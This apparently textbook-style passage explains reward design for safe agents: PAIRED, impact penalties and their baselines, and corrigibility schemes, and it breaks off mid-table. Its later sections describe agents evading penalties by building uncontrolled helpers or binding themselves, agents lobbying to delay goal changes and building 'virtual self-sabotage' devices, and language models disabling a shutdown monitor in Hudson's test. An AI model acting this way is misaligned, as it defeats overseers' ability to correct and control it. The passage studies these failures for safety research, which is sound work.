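PAIRED trains a protagonist on generated levels and rewards the generator for the antagonist's lead over the protagonist. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) developed it in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* because a generator rewarded only for the protagonist's failures would build impossible mazes. The antagonist's lead estimates *regret*, the difference between the best achievable score and the score an agent gets. The generator gets no reward for an impossible maze, because both agents fail, or for a maze that both solve equally well. If quick solutions score higher, the largest gap comes from the easiest maze that the protagonist still can't solve.

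Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on human-designed mazes. PAIRED's protagonists solved a labyrinth in 40% of trials and a harder maze in 18%. Agents trained against a generator that only minimised their score solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and agents trained on random mazes solved neither.

The protagonist's reward is its own score minus the antagonist's. Each agent plays in its own copy of the maze, so the protagonist can't lower the antagonist's score and can increase its reward only by improving its own score. The subtraction is therefore harmless for the same reason as in a difference reward. The antagonist can't interfere with the protagonist either, as it could in a shared maze.

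The generator influences both scores, so it can widen the gap by holding the protagonist back. This is partly intended, since a maze that exposes a weakness also lets the protagonist practise. It becomes a problem when the generator can treat the two agents differently, as in the developers' story of a generator that pushed harder on the protagonist's joints, because the theory assumes that both agents face the same conditions. This failure does not always occur. In the published experiment with a simulated hopping robot, PAIRED's generator kept the task solvable, and the trained robot coped better with unfamiliar weights and friction than one trained against a generator that only minimised the robot's score.

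Dennis and colleagues prove that PAIRED produces a protagonist with the smallest possible worst-case regret if training has reached a Nash equilibrium and the generator and antagonist are jointly responding to the protagonist as well as possible. They acknowledge that training several agents together may never converge. Until it does, the antagonist's score may be a poor estimate of the best achievable score. If both agents score 0.5 in a maze where 1 is possible, the estimated regret is zero, so the generator gets no reward for offering that maze.

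PAIRED's measure of the gap can also reward luck. Each agent plays a maze several times, and the generator's reward is the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average, which Dennis and colleagues found made the reward less noisy. But suppose a maze has a fork, the agents can't see which branch leads to the goal, and a correct guess scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If two equally skilled agents make four attempts each, the antagonist's expected best score is 0.94 and the protagonist's expected average is 0.5, so the expected gap is 0.44. The generator can therefore earn reward from guessing games, much as a curious agent can earn it from static.

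PAIRED rewards its generator separately for each level, so the generator gains nothing by planning how the protagonist will develop. A generator rewarded for the total gap over a whole training run would have an incentive to choose levels that teach the protagonist little, because each skill the protagonist learns reduces the gaps the generator can create later.

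## Impact penalties and the choice of baseline

An impact penalty applies the comparison used in difference rewards to the whole environment instead of a team's score, and subtracts the difference from the agent's reward. It is meant to prevent *side effects*, which are harmful changes, such as a broken vase, that the task doesn't require and the designer didn't think to forbid.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent a total reward at each step of

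r − β·d(current state, baseline state),

where r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the current state deviates from the baseline, and β sets the weight of the penalty. They compare breaking a vase with breaking eggs for an omelette. Both are irreversible, so a strict rule against irreversible changes would also forbid the omelette. A penalty is more flexible. Suppose each breakage costs 5 points, walking around the vase costs 1, and an omelette made from two eggs earns 50. The agent then walks around the vase and breaks the eggs.

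Impact penalties and improvement rewards both depend on the difference between the current state and a baseline. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that side-effects research uses the baseline to measure impact, not to judge performance. In both cases, though, the agent can change either the current state or the baseline, and it can reduce an impact penalty by moving either one closer to the other.

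An impact penalty is most like a reward for improvement when it applies to changes in the deviation, d. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews a proposal that imposes a penalty of γ·d(next) − d(now) at each step. The terms telescope, so after T steps only γᵀ times the final deviation remains. This is potential-based shaping with −d as the potential, except that the potential doesn't return to zero at the end. A robot that overturned all the furniture and put it back before the end would incur no net penalty. Krakovna and colleagues' penalty instead applies to the deviation itself at every step, so with a fixed baseline a longer disruption incurs a larger penalty.

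### Three baselines

Researchers mainly discuss three baselines:

- The *starting-state baseline* is the state in which the agent began.
- The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in now had the agent done nothing since the start.
- The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in now had the agent done nothing in place of its last action only. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced it.

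Suppose a robot in a room with a burning candle closed the window five minutes ago and has just picked up a cup. The candle, the window and the cup have all changed from the starting state. Only the window and the cup differ from the inaction baseline, because the candle would have burned down anyway. Only the cup differs from the stepwise inaction baseline.

Doing nothing is not always a sensible default. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. A stepwise penalty would not count coffee the agent spills in the car, since the crash would have spilled it too. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, add that the inaction baseline has the same problem if the agent takes over a car that is already moving. They suggest that experts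 could design a safe default policy for such tasks, but this takes time and isn't always feasible.

### Measures of deviation

The designer also has to choose d. Krakovna and colleagues start from the *reachability* of state y from state x, R(x; y). In a world without randomness, R(x; y) is γᵣᴺ, where N is the fewest steps needed to get from x to y and γᵣ is a discount factor. It equals 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. With γᵣ = 1, the undiscounted version, R is 1 for every state the agent can eventually reach.

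They compare three measures, in which s′ is the baseline state and s the current one:

- *Unreachability* is 1 − R(s; s′), the difficulty of getting back to the baseline.
- *Relative reachability* is the average, over all states x, of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0). It measures how many states have become harder to reach.
- *Attainable utility*, which comes from Turner and colleagues, is the average of |V(s′) − V(s)| over a set of reward functions, where V is the highest return the agent could earn from a state under each function.

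Suppose a room contains two vases, each intact or broken, so the room has four possible states. From the baseline, with both vases intact, the agent can reach all four. After breaking one vase it can reach two, and after breaking both it can reach only one. Undiscounted relative reachability gives a penalty of 0.5 for breaking one vase and 0.75 for breaking both. Unreachability gives a penalty of 1 in both cases, so an agent that has to break one vase has no reason to spare the other.

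Relative reachability counts only decreases, while attainable utility counts all changes, but a designer can make either choice with either measure. Suppose breaking a vase lowers the return available for arranging flowers from 5 to 0 and, by clearing the path, raises the return available for reaching the window from 5 to 6. The average change is 3 if all changes count and 2.5 if only decreases count. Turner and colleagues count increases because an agent that avoids being switched off keeps abilities it would otherwise lose, and a penalty on decreases alone would not discourage this. Krakovna and colleagues warn that counting increases can hinder improvements that people want.

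None of these measures distinguishes the changes people mind from the ones they don't. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a chemical plant and pays a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. It would choose a reaction that produces a small amount of toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste. Raising the penalty could shut the plant down, and lowering it would not make the agent prefer the harmless reaction. The designer could choose reward functions for attainable utility that reflect what people value, but would then face the original difficulty of specifying everything that matters.

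### Sushi, a vase and a box

Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baseline and measure in three *gridworlds*, small simulated worlds made of squares. The agent used tabular Q-learning, which stores an estimated return for every action in every state. It trained for 10,000 episodes, the last 1,000 without random exploration, and earned 50 points for completing its task. The researchers repeated each experiment with 20 random seeds and scaled the results so that 1 stands for the behaviour they wanted and 0 for the behaviour they wanted to avoid.

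For each penalty, they tried eight values of the weight β, from 0.1 to 300, and kept the one that worked best. A score of 0 therefore means that none of the eight did better.

In the sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it when it arrives. The agent has to reach a goal square, and it can get there equally fast with or without knocking the dish off the belt. An agent without a penalty scored 0.8, because it left the dish alone most of the time. With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0. Once the person eats the sushi, states containing it can no longer be reached, and the agent can prevent this loss by taking the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*. The inaction baselines avoided it, because the person also eats the sushi when the agent does nothing.

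Unreachability did not cause interference even with the starting-state baseline, but only because the agent can't return to the starting state whatever it does. The penalty is always 1, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer one route over another.

In the vase world, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns its 50 points for taking the vase off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps. Without a penalty, the agent scored 0.98. With the inaction baseline, it scored 0 under many versions of the penalty, because it took the vase off the belt, collected the reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break. This is *offsetting*, undoing an effect so that the world returns to the baseline.

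In the box world, a box blocks the way to the goal, and the agent loses a point for each move. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner and can't retrieve it. On a slightly longer route, it pushes the box sideways. It can push the box back, but then ends up on the wrong side of it, so the agent can't restore the exact starting state after either route. Unreachability gives both routes the maximum penalty and scored 0 with every baseline. The other two measures penalize the corner route more, because a box in the corner rules out more future states, and they scored close to 1.

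| World and measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi, relative reachability or attainable utility | Takes the dish | Good | Good |
| Sushi, unreachability | Good | Good | Good |
| Vase, discounted measures | Good | Mostly puts it back | Good |
| Vase, undiscounted, counting only decreases | Good | Good | Good |
| Vase, undiscounted, counting all changes | Good | Puts it back | Good |
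| Box, unreachability | Corner | Corner | Corner |
| Box, relative reachability or attainable utility | Good | Good | Good |

Attainable utility counting only decreases was the one discounted measure that sometimes kept the vase safe. Krakovna and colleagues attribute this to training that had not converged. The undiscounted result has a better explanation. The agent can always put a rescued vase back on the belt, so rescuing it removes no options. A measure that counts only lost options therefore does not penalize the rescue, leaving the agent no penalty to escape by putting the vase back.

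Turner and colleagues got similar results in their tests of attainable utility. Their agent blocked a pallet on its way to a person when it used the starting-state baseline, and put the rescued vase back when it used the inaction baseline. Only one of the versions they compared got the best outcome in all five worlds. It used the stepwise baseline, counted all changes and looked several steps ahead.

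The reward functions in those tests were random, and as few as five were enough to prevent side effects. The penalty could also stop the agent from doing its task. Turner and colleagues divide the total change by the total return available after doing nothing, then multiply the result by a weight λ. Reaching the goal ends the episode, and the agent can then earn no more return under any of the reward functions. The penalty for finishing is therefore exactly λ, so an agent that earns 1 point for finishing never finishes when λ is above 1.

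### Why the agent breaks the vase it saved

Suppose the agent earns 50 points for saving the vase on step 2 of 20, then loses 1 point per step for as long as the world differs from the inaction baseline, in which the vase is broken. If it leaves the vase in safety, it loses 18 points and ends with 32. If it puts the vase back and the difference disappears after three steps, it loses 3 points and ends with 47. Even if the penalty were a hundred times smaller, the agent would still score more by putting the vase back (49.97) than by leaving it in safety (49.82).

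With the stepwise baseline, the agent receives one penalty for rescuing the vase. On the next step, the baseline already includes the rescued vase, so the agent receives no penalty for leaving it alone and a further penalty for putting it back.

The agent in the vase world does the useful work first and the damage afterwards, the reverse of sabotage-then-repair. Both patterns exploit a reward that counts a gain but not the loss that cancels it. This agent gets 50 points when it takes the vase off the belt and loses none when it puts the vase back. The impact penalty gives it a reason to put the vase back, which it wouldn't otherwise have. If the designer subtracted 50 points for putting the vase back, as a signed difference would, the agent would end with −3 and would score higher by leaving the vase off the belt.

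### Keeping options open without taking the sushi

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues argue that a broken vase matters because someone may later want to put flowers in it. They therefore reward the agent for how well it could perform a random future task from its current state. This reward is based on the current level of open options, and in the sushi world the agent took the dish in every episode.

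They define an agent as having an *interference incentive* if, when it is rewarded only for future tasks and not for the current one, some policy earns more than the default policy, such as doing nothing. In their simplest example, if the agent does nothing, one state changes irreversibly into another, as when someone eats food. The agent gains by preventing the change unless future tasks in the second state are more than 1/(1 − γ) times as likely as tasks in the first, which is 100 times when γ = 0.99.

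The solution is to imagine a second agent that starts from the inaction baseline and attempts the same future task. If the real agent needs n steps and the imagined one needs m, the reward is γ to the power of the larger number. The real agent therefore gains nothing by being able to do more than the imagined one. If the person eats the sushi by default, the imagined agent can never complete a task that requires the sushi, so saving the dish earns nothing. This provably removes interference in worlds without randomness, because the reward can never exceed γᵐ and doing nothing always earns exactly γᵐ.

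With this change, the agent stopped taking the dish. The change also reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode when the rewards were estimated by a small neural network instead of calculated exactly.

Subtracting the baseline alone would not have stopped the agent from taking the sushi. In a run of fixed length, the agent can't affect this baseline, so, as with a student's pre-test, subtracting it would not change which policy is best. The incentive to take the sushi disappears only because the reward ignores any advantage over the baseline. In an improvement reward, by contrast, ignoring part of the difference lets the agent gain reward by going round in circles.

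Randomness complicates the comparison with a baseline. Suppose a visitor knocks over a vase in one visit out of ten. Krakovna and colleagues want the agent to leave the visitor alone on that visit and to avoid breaking the vase on the other nine. To do this, the agent would have to compare its world with one in which the visitor makes the same movements, and Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to make that comparison possible outside a simulation.

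### Closing the door behind you

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) give an example in which the agent ought to offset, although the vase experiments make offsetting look like a fault that the stepwise baseline corrects. An agent has to go to the store and opens the front door to leave. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. Closing the door undoes an effect of the agent's own action, just as putting the vase back on the belt does.

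Suppose the penalty for a broken vase is 10 points. A stepwise penalty that looks ahead to delayed effects penalizes the agent 10 points when it opens the door, because the vase would break if the agent then did nothing. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break by default, so walking away adds no further penalty. Closing the door takes an extra step and doesn't remove the 10-point penalty. If the penalty counts all changes, saving the vase adds another 10 points. The inaction baseline instead compares the outcome with one in which the agent never left the house and the vase is intact, so closing the door avoids the penalty for breaking it.

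Krakovna and colleagues conclude that offsetting is bad when it undoes what the task was meant to achieve and good when it undoes anything else. The stepwise baseline discourages both kinds, so they recommend the inaction baseline with a task reward that continues for as long as the task remains done. If the agent in the vase world earned 2 points for every step on which the vase was safe, and lost 1 for differing from the baseline, it would gain a point per step by leaving the vase alone. This task reward is a level reward, which also stops a cleaning robot from making messes.

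Lindner and colleagues accept the distinction but object to the remedy on three grounds. First, a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to outweigh the penalty for other side effects of the finished state. Second, many tasks have no finished state, because the agent earns reward bit by bit. Third, an agent that keeps receiving reward after the task is done has a reason to stop people from switching it off. They call offsetting "still an unsolved problem".

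The objection about switching off applies to any level reward that continues while the agent runs, so it isn't specific to impact penalties. The objection about tasks without a finished state is harder to answer. A designer could restart the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a reward. The baseline would then include the rescued vase but not the open door, since the agent earns nothing until it reaches the store. But if the agent earned a little reward at every step, the baseline would restart each time and become the stepwise baseline.

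Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph, a map of which events cause which. The agent would be free to undo anything except the consequences of reaching its goal. In the vase world, the intact vase is a consequence of the rescue, so it would be protected. The open door is only a means of getting to the store, so the agent could close it. The method requires a correct graph, and they leave open how to extend it to tasks without a goal state.

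Naiff and Goel argue that an agent should usually undo short-lived effects, but that reversing an old change can do serious harm because people may have made decisions based on it. If an agent built a footbridge a year ago and people now use it to get to work, removing the bridge would bring the world closer to the inaction baseline but take away their route. Naiff and Goel suggest comparing a plan for a limited period with doing nothing for the same period. The agent would then have a reason to close a door it has just opened, but none to remove the bridge.

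### Side effects of language-model agents

The stepwise baseline remains in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) adopts it because it penalizes each action only once and does not penalize inaction. In recent work on language models that send emails and edit records, researchers more often check directly for unrequested changes.

Such changes are common. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced. The models made a change the user had not authorised in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the goal. Many of these cases involved ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked a question first. On the other tasks, the rate among successful runs was 4.1%. The benchmark compares each change with a list of permitted ones, not with a baseline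 state, so an agent can't erase a violation by undoing the change afterwards.

Training rewards can overlook side effects. Abrich (2026) found in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* that the two benchmarks' automatic checkers, which also supply rewards for reinforcement learning, confirm the requested change but don't reliably confirm that nothing else changed.

Fei, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *StateForge*, build this second check into the reward. They run a reference solution in a simulated environment and record every difference between its starting and final states. The main part of the agent's reward is

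correct changes ÷ (requested changes + U),

where U measures the size of any unrequested changes. An agent that makes all four requested changes and also alters one unrelated value earns 4/5, or 0.8. If it restores that value, it earns 1. If it then reversed one of the requested changes, it would earn only 0.75.

This reward encourages good offsetting and discourages bad offsetting, because its reference is the starting state plus the changes that the task requires. It works only where the designer can say exactly what the final state should be. Fei and colleagues leave tasks with several acceptable outcomes to future work. They trained a four-billion-parameter model with this reward (plus a small bonus for correct formatting), and its score on a customer-service benchmark rose from 85.3% to 91.2%. They did not test the reward without U, so the result doesn't show how much the penalty contributed.

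The reward also has the same weakness as the starting-state baseline, because it penalizes the agent for a change even if someone else made it. Fei and colleagues use this deliberately in some of the examples that the model learns to imitate, where a program disrupts the agent's work and the agent has to repair it. But in a shared calendar, a colleague's new appointment would also count as an unrequested change. An agent could raise its score by deleting the appointment, just as the gridworld agent takes the sushi.

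Penalties can also make agents less helpful. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents grant favours that sometimes harm a team that isn't present. The paper reports that penalising such harm cut its rate from 43.9% to 24.1% of the favours granted in situations designed as traps. The share of requests that the agents granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%.

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapt attainable utility to language-model agents. Several overseers score each proposed action and a cautious default, and the penalty depends on the differences between the action's scores and the default's. The penalty's weight rises after a harmful outcome and falls after a safe one, which keeps the long-run rate of harm near the user's target. The default is an alternative to the agent's next action only, so this penalty, like the stepwise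 baseline, takes everything the agent has already done as given.

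## How an agent can shift the baseline of a penalty

An agent can exploit a penalty that takes its past actions as given, because it chooses those actions. Suppose a robot drops a vase from a tall building, and the vase takes three steps to hit the ground. The penalty is 10 points if the vase is broken in the actual world but intact in the stepwise inaction baseline. On the first step, the vase is in the air in the actual world and in the robot's hand in the baseline, so neither is broken. On the second step, the baseline includes the drop, so the vase is falling in both worlds. On the third step, it breaks in both. The robot receives no penalty, although it would have lost 10 points for smashing the vase directly.

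### Comparing predicted futures

The usual fix is the *inaction rollout*, a prediction of what will happen if the agent does nothing from some point on. The designer compares a rollout from the actual state with one from the baseline state. When the robot lets go of the vase, it immediately loses 10 points, because the vase ends up broken in the first rollout and intact in the second. This requires only a partial model of the environment, one that predicts the results of doing nothing.

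Krakovna and colleagues used the open door in the previous section to show that rollouts penalize the agent for starting a harmful process but give it no reason to stop the process later. The same fault has more serious consequences in the case of a car at a red light.

Suppose an agent earns 50 points for driving along a straight road to its destination. Once the car has accelerated, it keeps its speed unless the agent acts. Farther down the road, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. The agent loses 30 points if it hits the pedestrian and 1 point for lost time if it stops.

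| Baseline | Runs the light | Stops, then drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise, without rollouts | 50 | 49 |
| Stepwise, with rollouts | 20 | 19 |
| Inaction since the start | 20 | 49 |

With rollouts, the agent loses 30 points for accelerating, because the car would hit the pedestrian if the agent then did nothing. It loses them whether or not it stops at the light. Once the car is moving, the collision is the default, so the agent loses no more points for causing it. If the penalty counts every change and not only harm, the agent loses another 30 points for stopping, because stopping saves the pedestrian. Only the baseline that starts with a parked car gives the agent a reason to brake.

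A heavier penalty doesn't help. If the penalty were 60 points, the agent with rollouts would score −10 for running the light and −11 for stopping, so it would stay parked, even though a safe journey is possible. The agent with the inaction baseline would still drive, stop at the light and score 49.

Rollouts can also penalize an agent repeatedly for driving well. On the winding road from the previous section, doing nothing at any bend leads to a crash. Turning the wheel averts the crash at that bend, but if the agent then did nothing, it would crash at the next. The two predicted futures therefore differ at every bend. With a penalty of 2 points each time, a drive with twenty bends would lose 40 points even if nothing went wrong. The inaction baseline doesn't add a penalty for each turn of the wheel, because it compares the drive with a car that never left.

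### Building a helper

An agent with a stepwise baseline can avoid all further penalties by doing nothing, because the actual state and the baseline are then the same. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) shows how an agent can use this and still reach its goal. The agent builds a second robot to do the work and then stands still. It receives no penalty for anything the second robot does after that.

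Only the construction could be costly. In Armstrong's gridworld, the agent earns its reward when any robot first steps on a blue button. The penalty is a simple form of attainable utility, and it tracks how soon the agent could get a robot onto a red button if it tried. The agent then proceeds as follows:

1. It assembles the helper from parts lying beside it, but leaves off the legs.
2. It programs the helper to do nothing for two turns and then to pursue the blue button freely.
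3. It attaches the legs and switches the helper on. The agent's own quickest route to the red button is as short as before, so the measured value doesn't change.
4. It does nothing from then on, which keeps the penalty at zero.

In a more complicated world, the agent could program the helper so that, if the agent headed for the red button, the helper would assist or obstruct it just enough to keep the measured value constant. The helper could stop doing this as soon as it saw the agent doing something else.

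Krakovna replied to an earlier version of the argument, in which the penalty tied to the red button also kept the agent from gaining the power to teleport. She saw the helper as another delayed effect, which rollouts are meant to catch. The rollouts missed it in that version because the measured reward counted only the agent's own presses of the red button, and the helper never pressed it. If a helper achieved any of the measured rewards, it would appear in the prediction, and the agent would be penalized for building it. The designer could therefore add rewards that nearly any helper would trigger, such as one for reaching any state except the one just before the helper was built.

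Armstrong answered that this requires a general definition of a helper, which he suspects nobody can give. Krakovna disagreed, because the designer only has to recognise the starting state. Armstrong also argued, more convincingly, that the designer has to show that building the helper is penalised more than doing the work directly, not just that it is penalised. The agent is penalised once for building the helper, which can then adjust the measured values more finely than any simpler action could.

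They agree on what rollouts achieve. If the rollouts assume that the agent does nothing, the stepwise baseline turns into an inaction baseline that starts when the agent builds the helper, so the helper is no longer free to do as it likes. But Armstrong points out that the penalty now limits what the helper does and no longer what it is able to do. In the teleporting example, neither the agent nor the helper may press the red button, but the helper may gain the power to teleport, while the agent may not.

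The same gap exists under an ordinary inaction baseline. Suppose the agent starts eight steps from the red button and γ = 0.9, so the value of trying to reach the button is 0.9⁸, or 0.43. If the agent walks past the button at a distance of one step, the value rises to 0.9 and the agent is penalized for the increase of 0.47. If the helper walks past instead, the agent is still eight steps away and receives no penalty. The agent avoids the penalty only by building a helper that it can't control, because if it could send the helper onto the button with a shout, its own value would rise.

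A penalty for losing abilities is more robust. Suppose there is only one set of legs, and the agent gives them to the helper. The agent can no longer reach the red button, so its value falls and it incurs the penalty. It can avoid the penalty only by keeping the helper obedient, in which case it hasn't lost the ability to reach the button. Armstrong's results for the two baselines, without rollouts in the stepwise case, are as follows.

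| The penalty measures | Can a helper neutralise it under the stepwise baseline? | And under the inaction baseline? |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in how the world turns out | Yes | No |
| Abilities the agent loses | Yes | No |
| Abilities the agent gains | Yes | Mostly |

Relative reachability counts only lost options, so the argument does not undermine it when the baseline is inaction. Attainable utility was also meant to keep an agent from gaining power, but a helper largely defeats that purpose. In Armstrong's most extreme case, the agent is in a box inside the helper, which has promised to obey it only in circumstances that will never occur.

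A designer might want to count the helper's abilities as the agent's own. Armstrong objects that this has no clear meaning. A robot whose program only lets it go straight ahead can no more turn towards the red button than a boulder rolling past it can. The program determines the robot's path, just as momentum determines the boulder's.

The argument consists of worked examples and some mathematics, without experiments on trained agents. A real penalty might track thousands of reward functions, and keeping all of them constant would be much harder than keeping one constant. Armstrong concedes that more reward functions mean more constraints, but notes that a capable agent would also have many more ways to satisfy them.

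### Gaining by losing options

The agent can also evade the penalty without a helper. Armstrong concludes that it can do so by restricting its own future actions, because the penalty depends on what the agent could do later. In the gridworld, an agent that first made itself unable to turn while walking could go straight past the red button. It would never be in a position to press the button, so its measured ability wouldn't rise.

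Armstrong calls such penalties *dynamically inconsistent*, meaning that the agent would give up reward now to restrict its choices later. An ordinary reward maximiser gains nothing by this, because it can decline an option it doesn't want. Under these penalties, merely having the unwanted option lowers the agent's reward, so the agent can gain by removing it.

An agent can bind itself in this way even if it would not later change its mind. If the penalty for each action in each state is fixed, the agent will later carry out its original plan. Its earlier and later selves conflict when it replans at every step and starts the inaction baseline from the present. Before setting off in the car, it plans to stop at the red light, because its baseline is the parked car. Once it is moving, its new baseline includes the collision, so it expects no penalty for running the light and gains a point by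 not stopping. Measured against the parked-car baseline, stopping scores 49 and running the light scores 20. Before leaving, the agent would therefore give up as many as 29 points for an automatic brake that it could not later override.

The penalty rewards a good outcome, such as an automatic brake, in the same way as a bad one, such as an agent handing its power to an uncontrolled helper, because each removes something the agent could otherwise do.

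### Sabotage in an imagined world

An agent can also gain from a comparison with an imagined future. Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, found an example while designing a *corrigible* agent, one that doesn't resist when authorised people change its goal. Most goals lead an agent to resist, because it will achieve less of its current goal if it starts pursuing a different one.

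Holtman's agent runs a car factory. On each step it can do nothing, build ten petrol cars, build ten electric cars, or build nine petrol cars and use the spare capacity to lobby the public. A petrol car earns 2 points and an electric car 1. Without lobbying, people will press a button at the end of step 6 to change the agent's goal, after which each petrol car loses 2 points. Lobbying makes them press it earlier or later.

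Without correction, the agent lobbied for delay whenever lobbying had any effect. A factory that runs forever with γ = 0.9 shows why. Petrol cars earn 20 points a step under the old goal, worth 200 in total, while electric cars earn 10 a step under the new goal, worth 100. The agent therefore loses 100 points when the button is pressed, but only 2 for one step of lobbying.

Holtman's remedy is to compensate the agent when people press the button. It receives a single payment of

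(value under the old goal) − (value under the new goal),

which is 200 − 100 = 100. Adding the 100 it will earn from electric cars gives 200, exactly what it would have had without the button. In the simulation, the compensated agent never lobbied, even when one lobbying action could shift the press by five steps.

The value under the new goal appears twice in this sum. The agent earns it in reality, and the payment subtracts that value as calculated for an imagined agent. The two amounts cancel only if they are equal. But the two agents differ slightly, because the real one stores a complete reward function, with the old goal, the new goal and the rule for switching between them, while the imagined one stores only the new goal. They behave identically after the press, but a device that could read the agent's memory could tell them apart.

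So the agent can gain by building a device that checks the agent's memory and slows electric car production only if the new goal is the only one there. The device never activates in the real factory, where the agent still earns 100. In the imagined factory, it might cut the value from 100 to 40. The payment then rises to 200 − 40 = 160, and the agent earns 260 points in total instead of 200. Holtman calls this *virtual self-sabotage*. Like the agent that disabled its team's backup machine, this agent earns more because the outcome used for comparison looks worse.

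Holtman found the problem by trying to prove that the agent was safe. The proof required the world to react the same way whichever reward function the agent stores. Holtman then asked whether an agent could make that condition false, and added an action to the simulation that interrupts production to build the sabotage device. The agent chose this action in all five settings that Holtman reports. It also began to lobby for an earlier press, because discounting makes a reward worth more the sooner it comes. The press came after step 5 instead of step 6 with the weakest of the five lobbying powers, and after step 3 with the strongest.

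The simulated agent plans perfectly and knows exactly how its world works. The result therefore shows that the incentive exists and undoes part of the safety the reward was meant to provide, but not that an agent learning by trial and error would discover such a device.

One way to restore the condition is to hide the agent's memory. Holtman describes shielding, noise generators and penalties for entering a safety zone around the hardware, so that the agent would lose more than it gains by detecting the difference. But an agent with a mistaken theory of physics might still build a detector that it wrongly believes will work, because its reward depends on its own predictions.

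Holtman prefers to change the comparison so that the imagined agent stores the same complete reward function as the real one but acts only on the new goal. A device that reads either agent's memory then finds no difference. Holtman proves that an agent with this design is indifferent to the button, however the world reacts to its stored goal. The proof still assumes that nothing in the environment can make the agent lose its reward function.

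The other half of the payment causes a problem that the revision doesn't fix. The agent gains whenever its imagined future under the old goal improves, so it invests as if people will never press the button. In one simulation, it stopped production on step 6, just before the press, to build a line that could make 20 petrol cars a step, and then never used it. In the factory that runs forever, such a line would raise the value under the old goal from 200 to 400, and the agent would lose one step's production to build it.

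### Rewarding the choice instead of compensating the loss

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) avoids subtracting the value under the new goal. The agent can accept or refuse any change to its goal without penalty. For each action, it immediately receives the value it predicts the action would have if it refused all changes, plus a small bonus δ if it actually accepts them. It ignores later rewards when choosing.

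In the factory with δ = 1, building petrol cars and accepting changes earns 200 + 1 = 201. Building them and refusing changes earns 200. Lobbying and accepting earns 199, because it sacrifices one car. The agent therefore builds petrol cars, doesn't lobby, and accepts the new goal when it comes.

Under this formula, the agent gains nothing from virtual self-sabotage, because the reward doesn't include the value under the new goal. The imagined agent also keeps the real agent's stored goal and only behaves as if it had the old goal, much as in Holtman's revised design. However, the value of refusing changes counts positively toward the reward, so the agent still gains by raising it. It would also build the unused petrol line, since the step spent building is worth 0.9 × 400 + 1 = 361 points.

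Hudson notes another gap. The agent loses no reward by refusing a request, so it has no reason to give up reward to prevent one. But it has no reason to avoid an action that blocks requests without lowering its reward, so people have to make tampering lower its reward at least slightly.

In a gridworld test, agents trained this way accepted shutdown in 89% and 92% of runs in two environments where the request came about 90% of the time. The rates for four other training methods were below 10%. Hudson also gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and warned them that a monitor would shut them down if it caught them. When told that they could disable the monitor, the models did so in 73.4% of cases. When Hudson described the transformed goal in the prompt, the rate fell to 1.0%, although the models still tried to cheat about as often. Neither test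 gave an agent the chance to build a sabotage device, so only the formula supports the claim that the method avoids self-sabotage.

### What the remedies cost

For impact penalties, the most direct remedy is to use the inaction baseline and reward the agent only while the task remains done. The agent cannot alter what would have happened without it, and the continuing reward keeps it from putting the rescued vase back on the belt. The continuing reward has the drawbacks that Lindner and colleagues raised, such as giving the agent a reason to avoid being switched off. The baseline also requires somebody to work out what would have happened since the start without the agent, which becomes more speculative the longer the agent runs.

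The penalty also depends on how much time has passed, whereas standard reinforcement learning methods assume that a reward depends only on the current state and action. A designer could predict the states that would follow if the agent did nothing, pick one at random, and use it as the baseline throughout. But in the sushi world, a state from before the customer ate would again give the agent a reason to take the dish. The designer could instead calculate a single penalty at the start by comparing the predicted results of the agent's whole policy with those of doing nothing. This requires a complete model of the environment, while ordinary rollouts need only a partial one.

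Restarting the inaction baseline at each reward keeps the comparison short, but it also lets the agent shift the baseline, because damage becomes part of the default as soon as the next reward arrives. A delivery robot could leave a tap running, hand over its parcel, and begin the next trip with a baseline in which the house floods. The designer therefore has to add a rollout at every restart and at the end. The robot is then penalized for the predicted flood when it delivers the parcel, but, as with the red light, it gains nothing by going back afterwards to close the tap.

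The method also works only where rewards are rare, since frequent ones turn it back into the stepwise baseline.

The future-tasks method of Krakovna and colleagues, described in the previous section, compares the agent with an imagined one that attempts the same later task from the default state. The method runs the default policy from the start of the episode, and each task is to reach one randomly chosen state. A vase that breaks ten steps after the agent dropped it still counts against the agent, because the imagined agent starts from a world in which the vase never fell. In a world without randomness, the method gives the same incentives as relative reachability with an inaction baseline, so it also leaves an agent free to put the rescued vase back, unless the task reward continues while the vase is safe.

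Its main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. It was tested on puzzles in which an agent collects coins and can push boxes into places from which it can't retrieve them. An exact version caused no side effects with two boxes but ran out of memory with three. A small neural network that estimated the rewards could handle both, but its results were less reliable.

| Side effects per episode | No added reward | Future tasks, exact | Future tasks, estimated |
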